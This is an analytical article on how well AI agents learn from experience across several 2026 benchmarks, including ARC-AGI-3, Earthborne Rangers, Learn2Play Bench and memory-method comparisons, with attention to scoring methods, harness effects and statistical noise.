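In early July 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed twelve systems, and its top four entries all used models from the original paper. Claude Fable 5 and later models were not among them.

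### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

An agent may have a good average gain because it learns quickly after each change or because it retains what it learned before. Researchers call the ability to take in new information plasticity, and the ability to keep and reuse old information stability. The two can conflict, because an agent that revises its beliefs after every surprise adapts quickly but may discard beliefs that are still true.

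Asawa and colleagues separate them by looking at where in the sequence the gain occurs. They divide each sequence into stretches at the points where conditions change, for example where the poker opponent changes. On the first item of a stretch, the agent has only its older experience to go on, so any gain there counts as stability. On the remaining items it has already seen something of the new conditions, and gain there counts as plasticity. Each part is weighted by its share of the items:

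stability = share of first items × average gain on first items ÷ headroom

plasticity = share of other items × average gain on other items ÷ headroom

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalised gain. In the invented example, suppose the wholesaler renames its columns after question 5. The stateless agent scores 0.30 on every question. The stateful agent scores 0.30 on question 1, because it has no experience yet, and 0.20 on question 6, because its old notes refer to columns that no longer exist. It scores 0.75 on the other eight questions. Its average gain on questions 1 and 6 is −0.05, so its stability is 0.2 × −0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about −1%. Its plasticity is 0.8 × 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or about 51%. The total is 50%, as before, even though the agent's old notes lowered its score on question 6, when it had no experience with the new columns.

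By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, but it adapted less well to new conditions. Full-history agents and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history showed practically no stability, so they gained mainly from seeing the same conditions repeatedly and did worse when conditions changed.

The stability figures are based on very few items. If every stage of every task counts as a separate stretch, only 20 of the 301 items come first in a stretch, and six of those are the first item of a task, when the agent has no experience to reuse. The measure also counts only the first item after a change, so an agent that recovers its memory of an old poker opponent one hand late gets credit for plasticity rather than stability.

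One agent in the sales task showed poor stability. After a forecast that scored 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and predicted that they would stay flat at about 230 a year. The next forecast scored 0.936. The agent then decided that it had underestimated the same product, and predicted growth of about 16% a year, up to 580. It had several years of experience by then, but it gave more weight to the latest small change in its score than to all of that experience.

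### Why a completion rate is not a measure of learning

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is much larger and closer to office work. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in one job. In one task, an engineer's company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first identifies which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then uses that list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security, and writes a notice to customers about chips already sold.

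The agent has to pass each level before it can attempt the next. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. If the agent fails a level and has no attempts left, the ladder ends and all the remaining levels count as failures.

The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels and 23.3% of the full ladders. It had two attempts at each level and was told the category of its mistake, but not the answer, between attempts. With one attempt and no feedback, it completed 42.2% of the levels.

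An agent that learned nothing could produce much the same figures, even though later assignments build on earlier ones. If it had a fixed 75% chance of passing any level it reached, it would pass level 1 on 75% of the ladders, level 2 on 56% (0.75 × 0.75), and so on up to level 5 on 24%. It would complete 46% of all levels, which is very close to the best system's score. A system could also learn a great deal and still score badly, because the later levels are harder. The average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5.

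The results are more promising when each level is scored only on the ladders where the agent passed the previous one. The typical system passed level 2 on 55% of the ladders where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of those where it had passed level 4, even though level 5 has a longer checklist. This could be a sign of learning. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that only the ladders that suited an agent got that far, and the typical system had just 14 of them.

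Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, and 16 of the 17 systems improved. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 rose most, from 27.0% to 40.2%. These gains also combine several effects. Some submissions would have passed on a second attempt without any feedback. Others passed because the agent corrected a particular mistake, which doesn't make it better at the next assignment. Both systems that used Qwen3.8-Max completed more of levels 1 to 3 but no more of levels 4 and 5, where gains would be more interesting.

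The paper reports no run without retained state, so it is unknown how much experience contributed. Zhao and colleagues say that finding out would require a matched comparison in which the agent returns to its initial state before each ladder. That would measure what transfers from one job to another, such as from chip design to accounting, where there may be little transfer. Measuring learning within a job would require resetting the agent between levels of the same ladder. The benchmark already supports most of this, because an agent can start partway up a ladder with prepared files. One could compare an agent that starts fresh at level 4 with one that has worked through levels 1 to 3, as long as both had the same files. Otherwise, the experienced agent might do better only because its old work was still in the folder.

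The choice of harness made a large difference. With the same six models and two attempts per level, the Hermes-Agent harness completed 28.2% of levels on average, and OpenClaw completed 16.8%. This may be partly because Hermes-Agent handles experience better, but a harness also affects how an agent plans, uses tools and checks its work, and completion rates don't show how much each of these contributed.

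### Starting sooner and finishing level

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* does include the matched comparison, and its results suggest that experience may save more time than it adds quality. Five agents worked through short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on several sensor networks. They usually had 30 minutes for each problem. The researchers scored every valid solution afterwards on hidden data, and then traced the best score an agent had reached at each moment. Their main measure is the average height of that curve:

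search score = (1 ÷ B) × ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

B is the time allowed, and best(t) is the score of the best solution found by time t, or zero if the agent has no valid solution yet. An agent can raise its search score by finding better solutions or by finding them earlier.

Keeping experience raised this score for all five agents. On a 100-point scale, Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9, Claude Opus 5 gained 7.5, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1, and GPT-5.4 gained 3.0. But the stateless agents nearly caught up by the deadline. The stateful agents' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 at the end, when the stateful version led for just two of the five agents.

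Much of the gain probably comes from getting started faster. With experience, Sonnet 4.6 produced its first valid solution 8.6 minutes earlier. If that solution scored about 70 points, the head start in a 30-minute run would add about 20 points to the search score (8.6 ÷ 30 × 70), which is nearly all of Sonnet's gain. A stateful agent still had its old code and knew how the test environment worked, so it could skip the initial setup work.

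The gains of the other three agents are harder to trust because the researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, its gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points. That is more than its average gain of 6.1 points and about as large as Opus 5's gain.

Another experiment tested agents that kept only the written insights from earlier tasks. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final solution. A head start would matter to an employer who needs an answer in ten minutes or pays for the agent's time, but would make little difference to one who leaves the agent running overnight.

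### What feedback teaches

The quality of agents' work improves more when they are told how they did. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. In the sequential runs, the agent saw the grader's feedback after each task and could write or revise a skill file, a set of instructions for later tasks. In the independent runs, the researchers wiped the agent's history and skill files before every task.

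On tasks where both runs produced valid output, the sequential runs scored higher in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, and the average improvement was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all tasks, they scored higher in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the average improvement was 0.071. Most of the benefit seems to come from history and feedback. In a smaller comparison, agents scored 0.469 when they started afresh, 0.585 when they kept their history and feedback, and 0.582 when they also maintained skill files.

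Guan and colleagues built their sequences from existing tests, a method that Asawa and colleagues ruled out. Agents had no particular hospital or law firm to get to know, so they could learn only more general things, such as a useful procedure or the kind of answer that the grader accepted. The healthcare results suggest that learning what the grader accepted mattered. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86 on questions that required an exact answer, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended questions, where another model judged the answer against a list of criteria. The model probably didn't learn that much medicine in a hundred tasks, and at least some of the larger gain likely came from how it phrased its answers. This is still learning on the job, since new employees also have to learn how their employer wants things written, but it is fairly shallow.

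The benefit of experience also depends on how closely the tasks are related. AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues (2026), controls this. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* describes AgentCL's sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks as testing both an agent's memory and its ability to combine lessons from different tasks.

An agent can lose the benefit of its experience if it applies lessons to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with sequences of code repairs in which several families of tasks recurred. When an agent used one shared memory for all the families, a lesson from one could do harm in another, and over 27 pairs of runs the agent scored slightly below a baseline agent that never updated its memory. When it stored its lessons by family and looked up only the relevant ones, it scored 0.055 above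 that baseline.

### Whether newer models gain more

So far there is no clear sign that gains grow from one generation of models to the next.

In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, less than the slightly older and smaller Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the older, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. On the machine-learning research tasks, Opus 5 gained much less than Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained a little more than GPT-5.4.

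The results of Guan and colleagues cover a longer span because they include GPT-4o, from 2024. They give some support to the view that newer models learn better, though they cover only three models. As a share of the room each model had to improve, the average gain was about 10% for GPT-4o, compared with 14% for Opus 4.7 and 22% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-4o's absolute gain of 0.077 was between those of Opus 4.7 (0.058) and GPT-5.3-Codex (0.098), but it started from a much lower score.

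Raw gains may also understate what strong models can learn. If a stateless agent needs only a few minutes to get started, experience can't save it more than that. A fair test would need tasks that even the newest models do badly at first, which *Continual Learning Bench* was designed to provide. Results for the models released since the spring would therefore be especially useful.

### Longer jobs and changing weights

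A matched comparison can show that earlier experience improved an agent's performance, at least on average and in the conditions tested, but it is much less informative about what happens over months. The research tasks come in series of three to five, and the longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* is 120 hands of poker. An agent in a real job might handle thousands of tasks. Its gains might level off, as they did in sales forecasting after the third year, or small mistakes in its notes might build up. The *Continual Learning Exam* is closest to a long job, but it is the only one of these experiments without a stateless comparison. It has up to 600 assignments in a single stream, which took Opus 5 about 33 hours with one attempt at each.

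Length also matters because the full record of a long job may not fit in the context. In EBR-bench, for example, the research institute Epoch AI has agents play through the opening of a game ten times, and only their notes reliably preserve details when the harness condenses the context. Agents with their full history performed well in short sequences, but that result may not hold under these conditions.

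All the agents in these experiments had frozen weights. Asawa and colleagues hope other researchers will submit systems that update their weights, but they tested none themselves. So we can't tell from their results whether a low gain reflects a limit of learning in context or a difficulty that any method would face. In the cohort studies, for example, the agents misread the evidence, and nightly training on their conclusions would have built the same errors into the weights. But in poker, training on a few thousand hands against the same opponents might well have taught the model what it had not learned from its notes. Testing this would require giving both kinds of agent the same hands.

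Most of the tasks also come from fields that the models surely knew from training, such as Python, sales forecasting and poker. The results are therefore very weak evidence of how an agent would handle something like the kiln notation.

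## Experiments with unfamiliar games

An agent can rely much less on its training in a game with unfamiliar rules than in a field it already knows. The model is unlikely to have read advice on such a game, so if the agent plays better on its tenth attempt than on its first, it has probably learned from its earlier attempts. Games also produce a score automatically, and an agent can play them repeatedly.

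A popular game is much less useful for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page with summaries of his reports, says that leading models could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire, but within months were winning over 90% of games at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. But people have written a great deal about the game, and the newer models may simply have been trained on more of that writing.

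Even an obscure game is more familiar to agents than the kiln notation, because they know from training roughly how card games, maps and puzzles work. They lack the game's particular rules, or the skill to play well by them.

### One board game, thirty times in a row

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) is the best-known negative result. Agents played Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game consists almost entirely of cards, so it matters little that many models still have poor vision. Agents played the first five days of the story, which take a person two to four hours, either 10 or 30 times in a row. They could complete up to 21 objectives each time.

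The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they could keep notes. They also knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the rest. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no visible improvement over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level.

Most of the agents' tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, random play takes 3.5, and both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1. Epoch's estimates of how long a day lasts fit a simple formula, if a player also draws one card from the 24-card deck each round:

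rounds per day ≈ 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

This gives the expert 15 rounds, the agents 7.7 and random play 5.3. The agents therefore had about half as long as the expert to complete objectives. They often pursued an objective without dealing with the hostile animal or obstacle that was wearing them down.

They also experimented little with their decks, although Epoch thinks the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A player chooses one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 broad types of deck. Each model used a single type in between 50% and 100% of the playthroughs meant for exploration. Newer models did not experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

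Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of, but it raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. This resembles the experiment that Greenblatt's claim suggested, and a small effect would support the claim. However, Epoch later added a correction saying that a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, produced a larger improvement. So the agents could use good instructions but couldn't work them out from experience. Still, explicit steps give away more of the solution than a colleague's notes might.

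The expert score of 20 in the July report also came from one person, who looked back on a recent playthrough. Epoch guessed that beginners would score between 0 and 8 on their first attempt. At that point, nobody had measured how quickly people learn the game.

### Newer models at the same game

Epoch has since measured learning more carefully. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the page that tracks the benchmark, describes a comparison between a normal run of ten playthroughs and a separate run of only two:

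learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in the long run − best of the two in the short run

In the short run, the agent knows from the start that both playthroughs count. Comparing against this run is fairer than comparing the beginning and end of one run, because an agent might deliberately use its early playthroughs to experiment instead of trying to do well. The learning score may slightly understate the benefit of experience, since an agent in the short run can also use its first playthrough to improve its second.

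At the end of July, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch attributes the change to better notes. The July headline is therefore out of date for the best agents, although it was probably right about the models it covered.

Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but dropped them because the extra eight had little effect. This fits the prediction that agents with frozen weights improve quickly and then level off, but it doesn't show that changing the weights would have improved them further.

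GPT-6 Astra caused a different problem by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the usual trouble with fatigue and travel. It got a perfect score on over half its attempts this way. Earlier models had played the card without seeing what it could do. The trick was a legitimate way to win, and the best human player had used it too, but Epoch wanted to know whether agents could learn the whole game. It therefore banned the card in September and published Astra's score under the new rule.

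Epoch now also has a better human comparison, for which it recruited 15 people from its staff's networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours of play. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others scored 21 out of 21. Since Astra's release, the leading models have on average scored above the median human player, and occasionally as high as the best one. The group was small and some members already knew the game, so their scores are weak evidence of how well people in general would play.

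The benchmark may still underestimate what agents can learn. Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch, found in July that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it wants to measure. That seems reasonable for a test of products as they are, but a company could easily add this step to its own harness.

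### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found much clearer improvement. Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote twenty text games with new rules that sometimes defy common sense. In one, an employee is promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from which ones he accepts or refuses.

The agent receives a goal and a list of the actions it can take, but not the rules. The same actions in the same situation always lead to the same result, and each attempt ends with a score. Agents made five attempts at each of fifteen games and ten attempts at each of five harder games. They could carry experience from one attempt to the next, and the researchers planned three separate trials for every game.

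Li and colleagues express each score as a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the proven maximum. They then measure improvement by comparing the end of a run with its beginning:

improvement = average of the last *k* attempts − average of the first *k* attempts

Here *k* is 2 for the shorter games and 3 for the longer ones. For example, an agent that scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60 has improved by 35 points. The harder games together make up half of the overall result.

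This measure doesn't include a stateless run, but Li and colleagues also tested agents that forgot everything between attempts. These agents' scores changed by +0.3 points with Kimi K3, −0.1 with GPT-5 Mini and −5.1 with Claude Opus 5, so scores don't rise simply because an agent reaches the later attempts. An agent that can't learn between attempts shouldn't get steadily worse either, so the −5.1 suggests that differences of about five points between systems may be noise.

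The table compares some of the eleven models with humans. OpenCode is a harness that works with models from many companies. The peak is the highest score in a trial, averaged over trials and games.

| Player | Peak | Average of all attempts | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
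| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The harness mattered a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak was 17 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in OpenCode, and Opus 5 also did better in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Li and colleagues think this is because companies train their models in these harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models. Opus 5.5 and Astra were not tested in their makers' harnesses, so the best current agents may perform better than the table shows.

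Agents that fell short often gave up on a question too early. In a game about making gems, Opus 5 saw one combination of high-grade gems fail and wrote itself a rule never to combine that grade again. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791. (With Kimi K3, an unedited record of earlier attempts worked better than any of the methods that condense it into lessons.)

In other cases the agent knew the rules but planned badly. The player in *Haunted Inn* assigns guests to rooms, and some guests can't stay in certain rooms or next to certain people. Opus 5 wrote these restrictions down correctly but gave each guest the first room the rules allowed, which left no safe room for the last one. On its next attempt it kept rooms free for the difficult guests. It had learned a better method, but the guests had also changed, so its slightly higher score doesn't prove that the method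 worked.

### How the agents compare with people

Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the top human players reach higher peaks than any agent they tested. However, the human figure of 84.3 is based on a separately chosen player for each game, the one with the highest peak among the 21 to 30 college students who played it, whereas an agent's figure averages its trials. Choosing players by their peak raises the human figure, partly by selecting for luck.

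According to the appendix, all participants together averaged a peak of 43.6 and an improvement of 10.4 points. In OpenCode, ten of the eleven models beat both figures. The best agents therefore learned these games far better than a typical student, and about as well as the best student in a large class. Opus 5 in Claude Code improved by 5.5 points more than the best human records, but that difference is within the noise.

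The students' average probably understates what they could have done. They earned a fee for taking part and extra money only for the highest scores, so many had little reason to persist. Unlike the agents, they also couldn't write code. In *Model Auditor*, where players probe a machine and then predict its behaviour, Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the hidden rule and scored 100 twice. The two best human players had mostly stopped probing by their last two attempts. A person with a spreadsheet and a stronger incentive might have done much better.

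Li and colleagues also compared how much people and agents explore. They measured how similar a player's actions were from one attempt to the next, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, which agrees with Epoch's finding that agents tried few kinds of deck. After a drop in score, people reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, and agents 22%.

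But the evidence is weaker than it looks. For this comparison, Li and colleagues chose the three people with the highest peaks in each game, so these people were bound to set more personal bests. The 33% is 13 cases out of 39, and four or five fewer would have removed the difference. All the agents used Opus 5 with various memory methods, but one version had no memory, so it couldn't have known that it was repeating itself. None of the agents ran in Claude Code or OpenCode, where Opus 5 did best.

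More exploration isn't always better. In *RedEye*, the player has to combine clues and then carry out a long rescue in the right order, and agents did well partly because they stuck to a plan that worked. People did better at games that depend on trying something new, such as the gem puzzle.

### When the surface changes

An agent that faces the same game five times could improve by memorising a good sequence of moves. Such memorising would be of little use to the tile wholesaler, whose staff never ask quite the same question twice. In half of the games, Li and colleagues therefore changed the characters, menus or layout between attempts but kept the underlying rules. They also ran unchanging versions of these games and compared how many points the agents gained per attempt in each version over ten attempts.

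| Agent | Points per attempt, same surface | Points per attempt, changing surface |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
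| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode and the two Gemini models learned roughly 40–55% more slowly when the surface changed. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 slowed down less, and Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow down. Differences of half a point in slope mean little, because the forgetful version of Opus 5 had a slope of about −0.5 instead of the expected zero.

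Judging by the logs, the agents seem to differ in what they learned. In the office game, Opus 5 noticed that the objects on a boss's desk indicate what that boss likes, and it used this to please bosses it had never met. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. GPT-5 Mini made the crudest mistake. In the king's game, it remembered which choice had worked but not why, so it kept serving whatever dish came first on the menu even after the menu changed.

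All the agents in the table still improved when the surfaces changed, so they weren't merely memorising moves. But Sonnet 5, which has the steepest slope in the table when nothing changes, has one of the lowest when something does. It would therefore look like the best learner in a test that only repeats identical tasks.

### Learning a puzzle while solving it

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter period, within a single attempt at a new game. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or even the aim. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so the agent has to remember what it learned.

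The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores agents by how few actions they need compared with people. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus. The score for a game is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two of five levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and gets stuck on the fourth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs but not how much computation it uses.

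The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. It considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that everyone can solve every game. The human action counts for each level come only from people who completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. With five levels per game, a model would get that score by matching a person's efficiency on the first level of about one game in thirteen and solving no other levels. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects.

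In a second harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. This harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions using OpenAI's method. At maximum effort in this harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

So the same model could score 37 points more when it kept a fuller record of its own work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result in the Standard harness. With so little reasoning to preserve, the benefit probably came mostly from the record of earlier moves. OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6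 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its context, while no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

The harness accounts for only part of the rise. Under the same conditions, in the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a large improvement. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW first did, combines the effect of the harness with the difference between the models.

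Later scores are higher still. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter and 72.56% for Tufa Labs, the team that won the benchmark's public competition.

### Better learning or practice at similar puzzles

A developer could raise these scores without making its model a better learner in general, by generating large numbers of similar puzzles and training the model on them until few games of this kind were new to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Those benchmarks represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" although the prompt never gave that code, so its training data had evidently included such puzzles.

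As a precaution, the foundation published only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 and made the private ones deliberately different. It also checked new games against the existing ones. If a single program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too alike. Narrow preparation seems to fail under these conditions. Researchers built a harness after studying three of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a further one.

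Broad practice on thousands of invented games is harder to rule out, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra had. Tufa Labs entered a contest devoted to this benchmark with an open-source system that can run offline, and its result suggests that targeting the benchmark can greatly improve a system's performance.

Developers can also pick the most flattering test conditions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that re-running an evaluation under different conditions is quick and helps with marketing. ARC Prize published Astra's results at all six effort settings, so readers can easily check how much the setting affects the score. It matters far more in the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, than in the Provider Adapter, where they range from 96.7% to 99.9%.

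Other games offer a rough test of how general the improvement is. If Astra had become much better at learning in general, it should also stand out in Li and colleagues' games. It did well, but its score rose by 23.8 points, close to the gains of several other models, and Opus 5.5 had a higher peak. OpenCode may have limited Astra's performance, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra stood out on Earthborne Rangers, but largely because of one card.

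Astra's results probably reflect both learning during the games and earlier training. It couldn't have memorised the private games, and it worked out their rules with less trial and error than the people who solved them, so it does learn within a game. It may well have acquired that skill by practising on similar puzzles, as someone who has played hundreds of video games picks up the next one quickly. It is less clear how far the skill extends beyond small puzzles with fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize itself notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

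### Why Earthborne Rangers looked so different

Epoch found no learning in July, and Li and colleagues found a lot of it in October. Some of the difference is due to newer models. None of the three models that Epoch followed over 30 playthroughs appears in Li and colleagues' study. When Epoch tested later models, they gained two or three objectives out of 21, or about 10–14 points on a scale of 100, and Opus 5.5 gained about 24 points. That is close to the 23 points it gained in the text games, though the two measures are too different for an exact match to mean much.

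Newer models can't be the only reason, because GPT-5 Mini improved by 9 points in the text games despite being older and much weaker than the models Epoch tested in July. The text games must also be easier to learn.

A playthrough of Earthborne Rangers doesn't fit in an agent's context window, so the agent has to condense its context several times. Epoch found that the timing can change a model's score by one to three objectives. But a larger context wouldn't have fixed the July result. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 later did better when the harness condensed their context at 250,000 tokens, as it had in July, than when it waited until the context was nearly full.

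Li and colleagues' agents also choose from a list of permitted actions, whereas a player of Earthborne Rangers has to build a deck and combine its cards well. Having such a list probably helps the agents, though no one has tested its effect separately. A short list of actions isn't enough by itself, since early models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, where they had only a handful of keys to choose from.

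Clearer feedback may matter more. In the text games, rules have consistent effects and the agent soon sees its final score. In Earthborne Rangers, the agent has to discover which objectives count, and a good deck can still lose if the agent plays it badly for the next few hours, so it is hard to know what to change after a poor result. The games with changing surfaces suggest that less consistent feedback slows learning but doesn't stop it.

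The harness is a weaker explanation. Claude Code and Codex added about 6 to 8 points of improvement in the text games but made no significant difference when Epoch tried them informally on Earthborne Rangers.

Running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on Li and colleagues' games would distinguish between the main explanations. If the models improved by 15 points or more, the July result would mostly reflect how hard Earthborne Rangers is to learn. That would matter for work, because many jobs also involve long tasks and late, ambiguous results. If the models barely improved, the change between July and October would mostly reflect better models.

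## Experiments on notes, memories and saved skills

Epoch attributed the agents' recent progress at Earthborne Rangers to better notes. The agents chose what to write in those notes, whereas a memory system uses a fixed procedure for at least part of that choice. The natural baseline for such a system is the unedited record, which it often fails to beat.

### How experience becomes text

The simplest method is reflection. When a task ends, the harness has the model write a few short lessons from it, then adds them to the prompt for every later task. In Reflexion, an early system from 2023, the lessons cover the rules the agent has inferred, which actions worked or failed, and what to try next. After question 1, the tile wholesaler's agent might write that "btr" holds pence for branch orders.

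Other systems store whole cases and retrieve the relevant ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each case pairs a past request with what the agent did about it. When a new request arrives, the harness converts it into a list of numbers that represents its content, finds the few stored requests with the most similar numbers, and copies those pairs into the context as examples. After the task, the system decides whether to store the new pair.

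ACE keeps a playbook, a list of short, numbered entries. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three roles, and one model can play them all. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context and notes which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns the lessons into new entries, and ordinary code merges them into the list. Each entry includes counts of how often it helped and did harm, so the wholesaler's playbook might contain "[db-00012] helpful=6 harmful=1: divide btr by 100 for branch orders". The ACE prompt printed in *AgentStream* (2026) tells the agent to prefer entries with high helpful counts and low harmful counts. The design also includes a step that removes near-duplicates, but according to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) the public code only adds entries, so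 the playbook grows quickly.

A saved skill is a procedure the agent can reuse, stored as written steps or as code it can run. For the wholesaler, it could be a query that lists overdue debts. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts such procedures only from successful attempts.

### Six kinds of memory in the same games

Li and colleagues tested several of these methods on their twenty text games, using the same model for each comparison. The full record keeps past attempts in the context and drops the oldest only when the context is full. ReasoningBank turns every attempt, successful or not, into a few general lessons. Between attempts, EvoTest rewrites the agent's guiding prompt and a small program that extracts the state of the game. Peak and improvement are defined as before.

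| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3, peak | Kimi K3, improvement | Opus 5, peak | Opus 5, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 63.3 | 16.9 | 60.9 | 11.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 1.8 | 66.1 | 9.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 14.8 | 64.8 | 11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 8.3 | 60.2 | 12.3 |
| AWM | 56.1 | 4.8 | 50.7 | 0.7 |
| Nothing | 54.7 | 0.3 | 53.4 | −5.1 |

The full record came first on both measures with Kimi K3 but third on both with Opus 5. Many of the differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. Kimi K3's three best peak scores are within two points of each other, while scores typically varied by three or four points between trials. With Opus 5, the top four methods' improvements are also too close to separate. AWM fairly clearly did badly, perhaps because agents often fail in unfamiliar games and AWM learns nothing from failures.

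With Kimi K3, EvoTest averaged 48.0 over all attempts, the same as the full record, but it barely improved. Either it learned nearly everything from the first attempt, or its way of choosing moves was better from the start.

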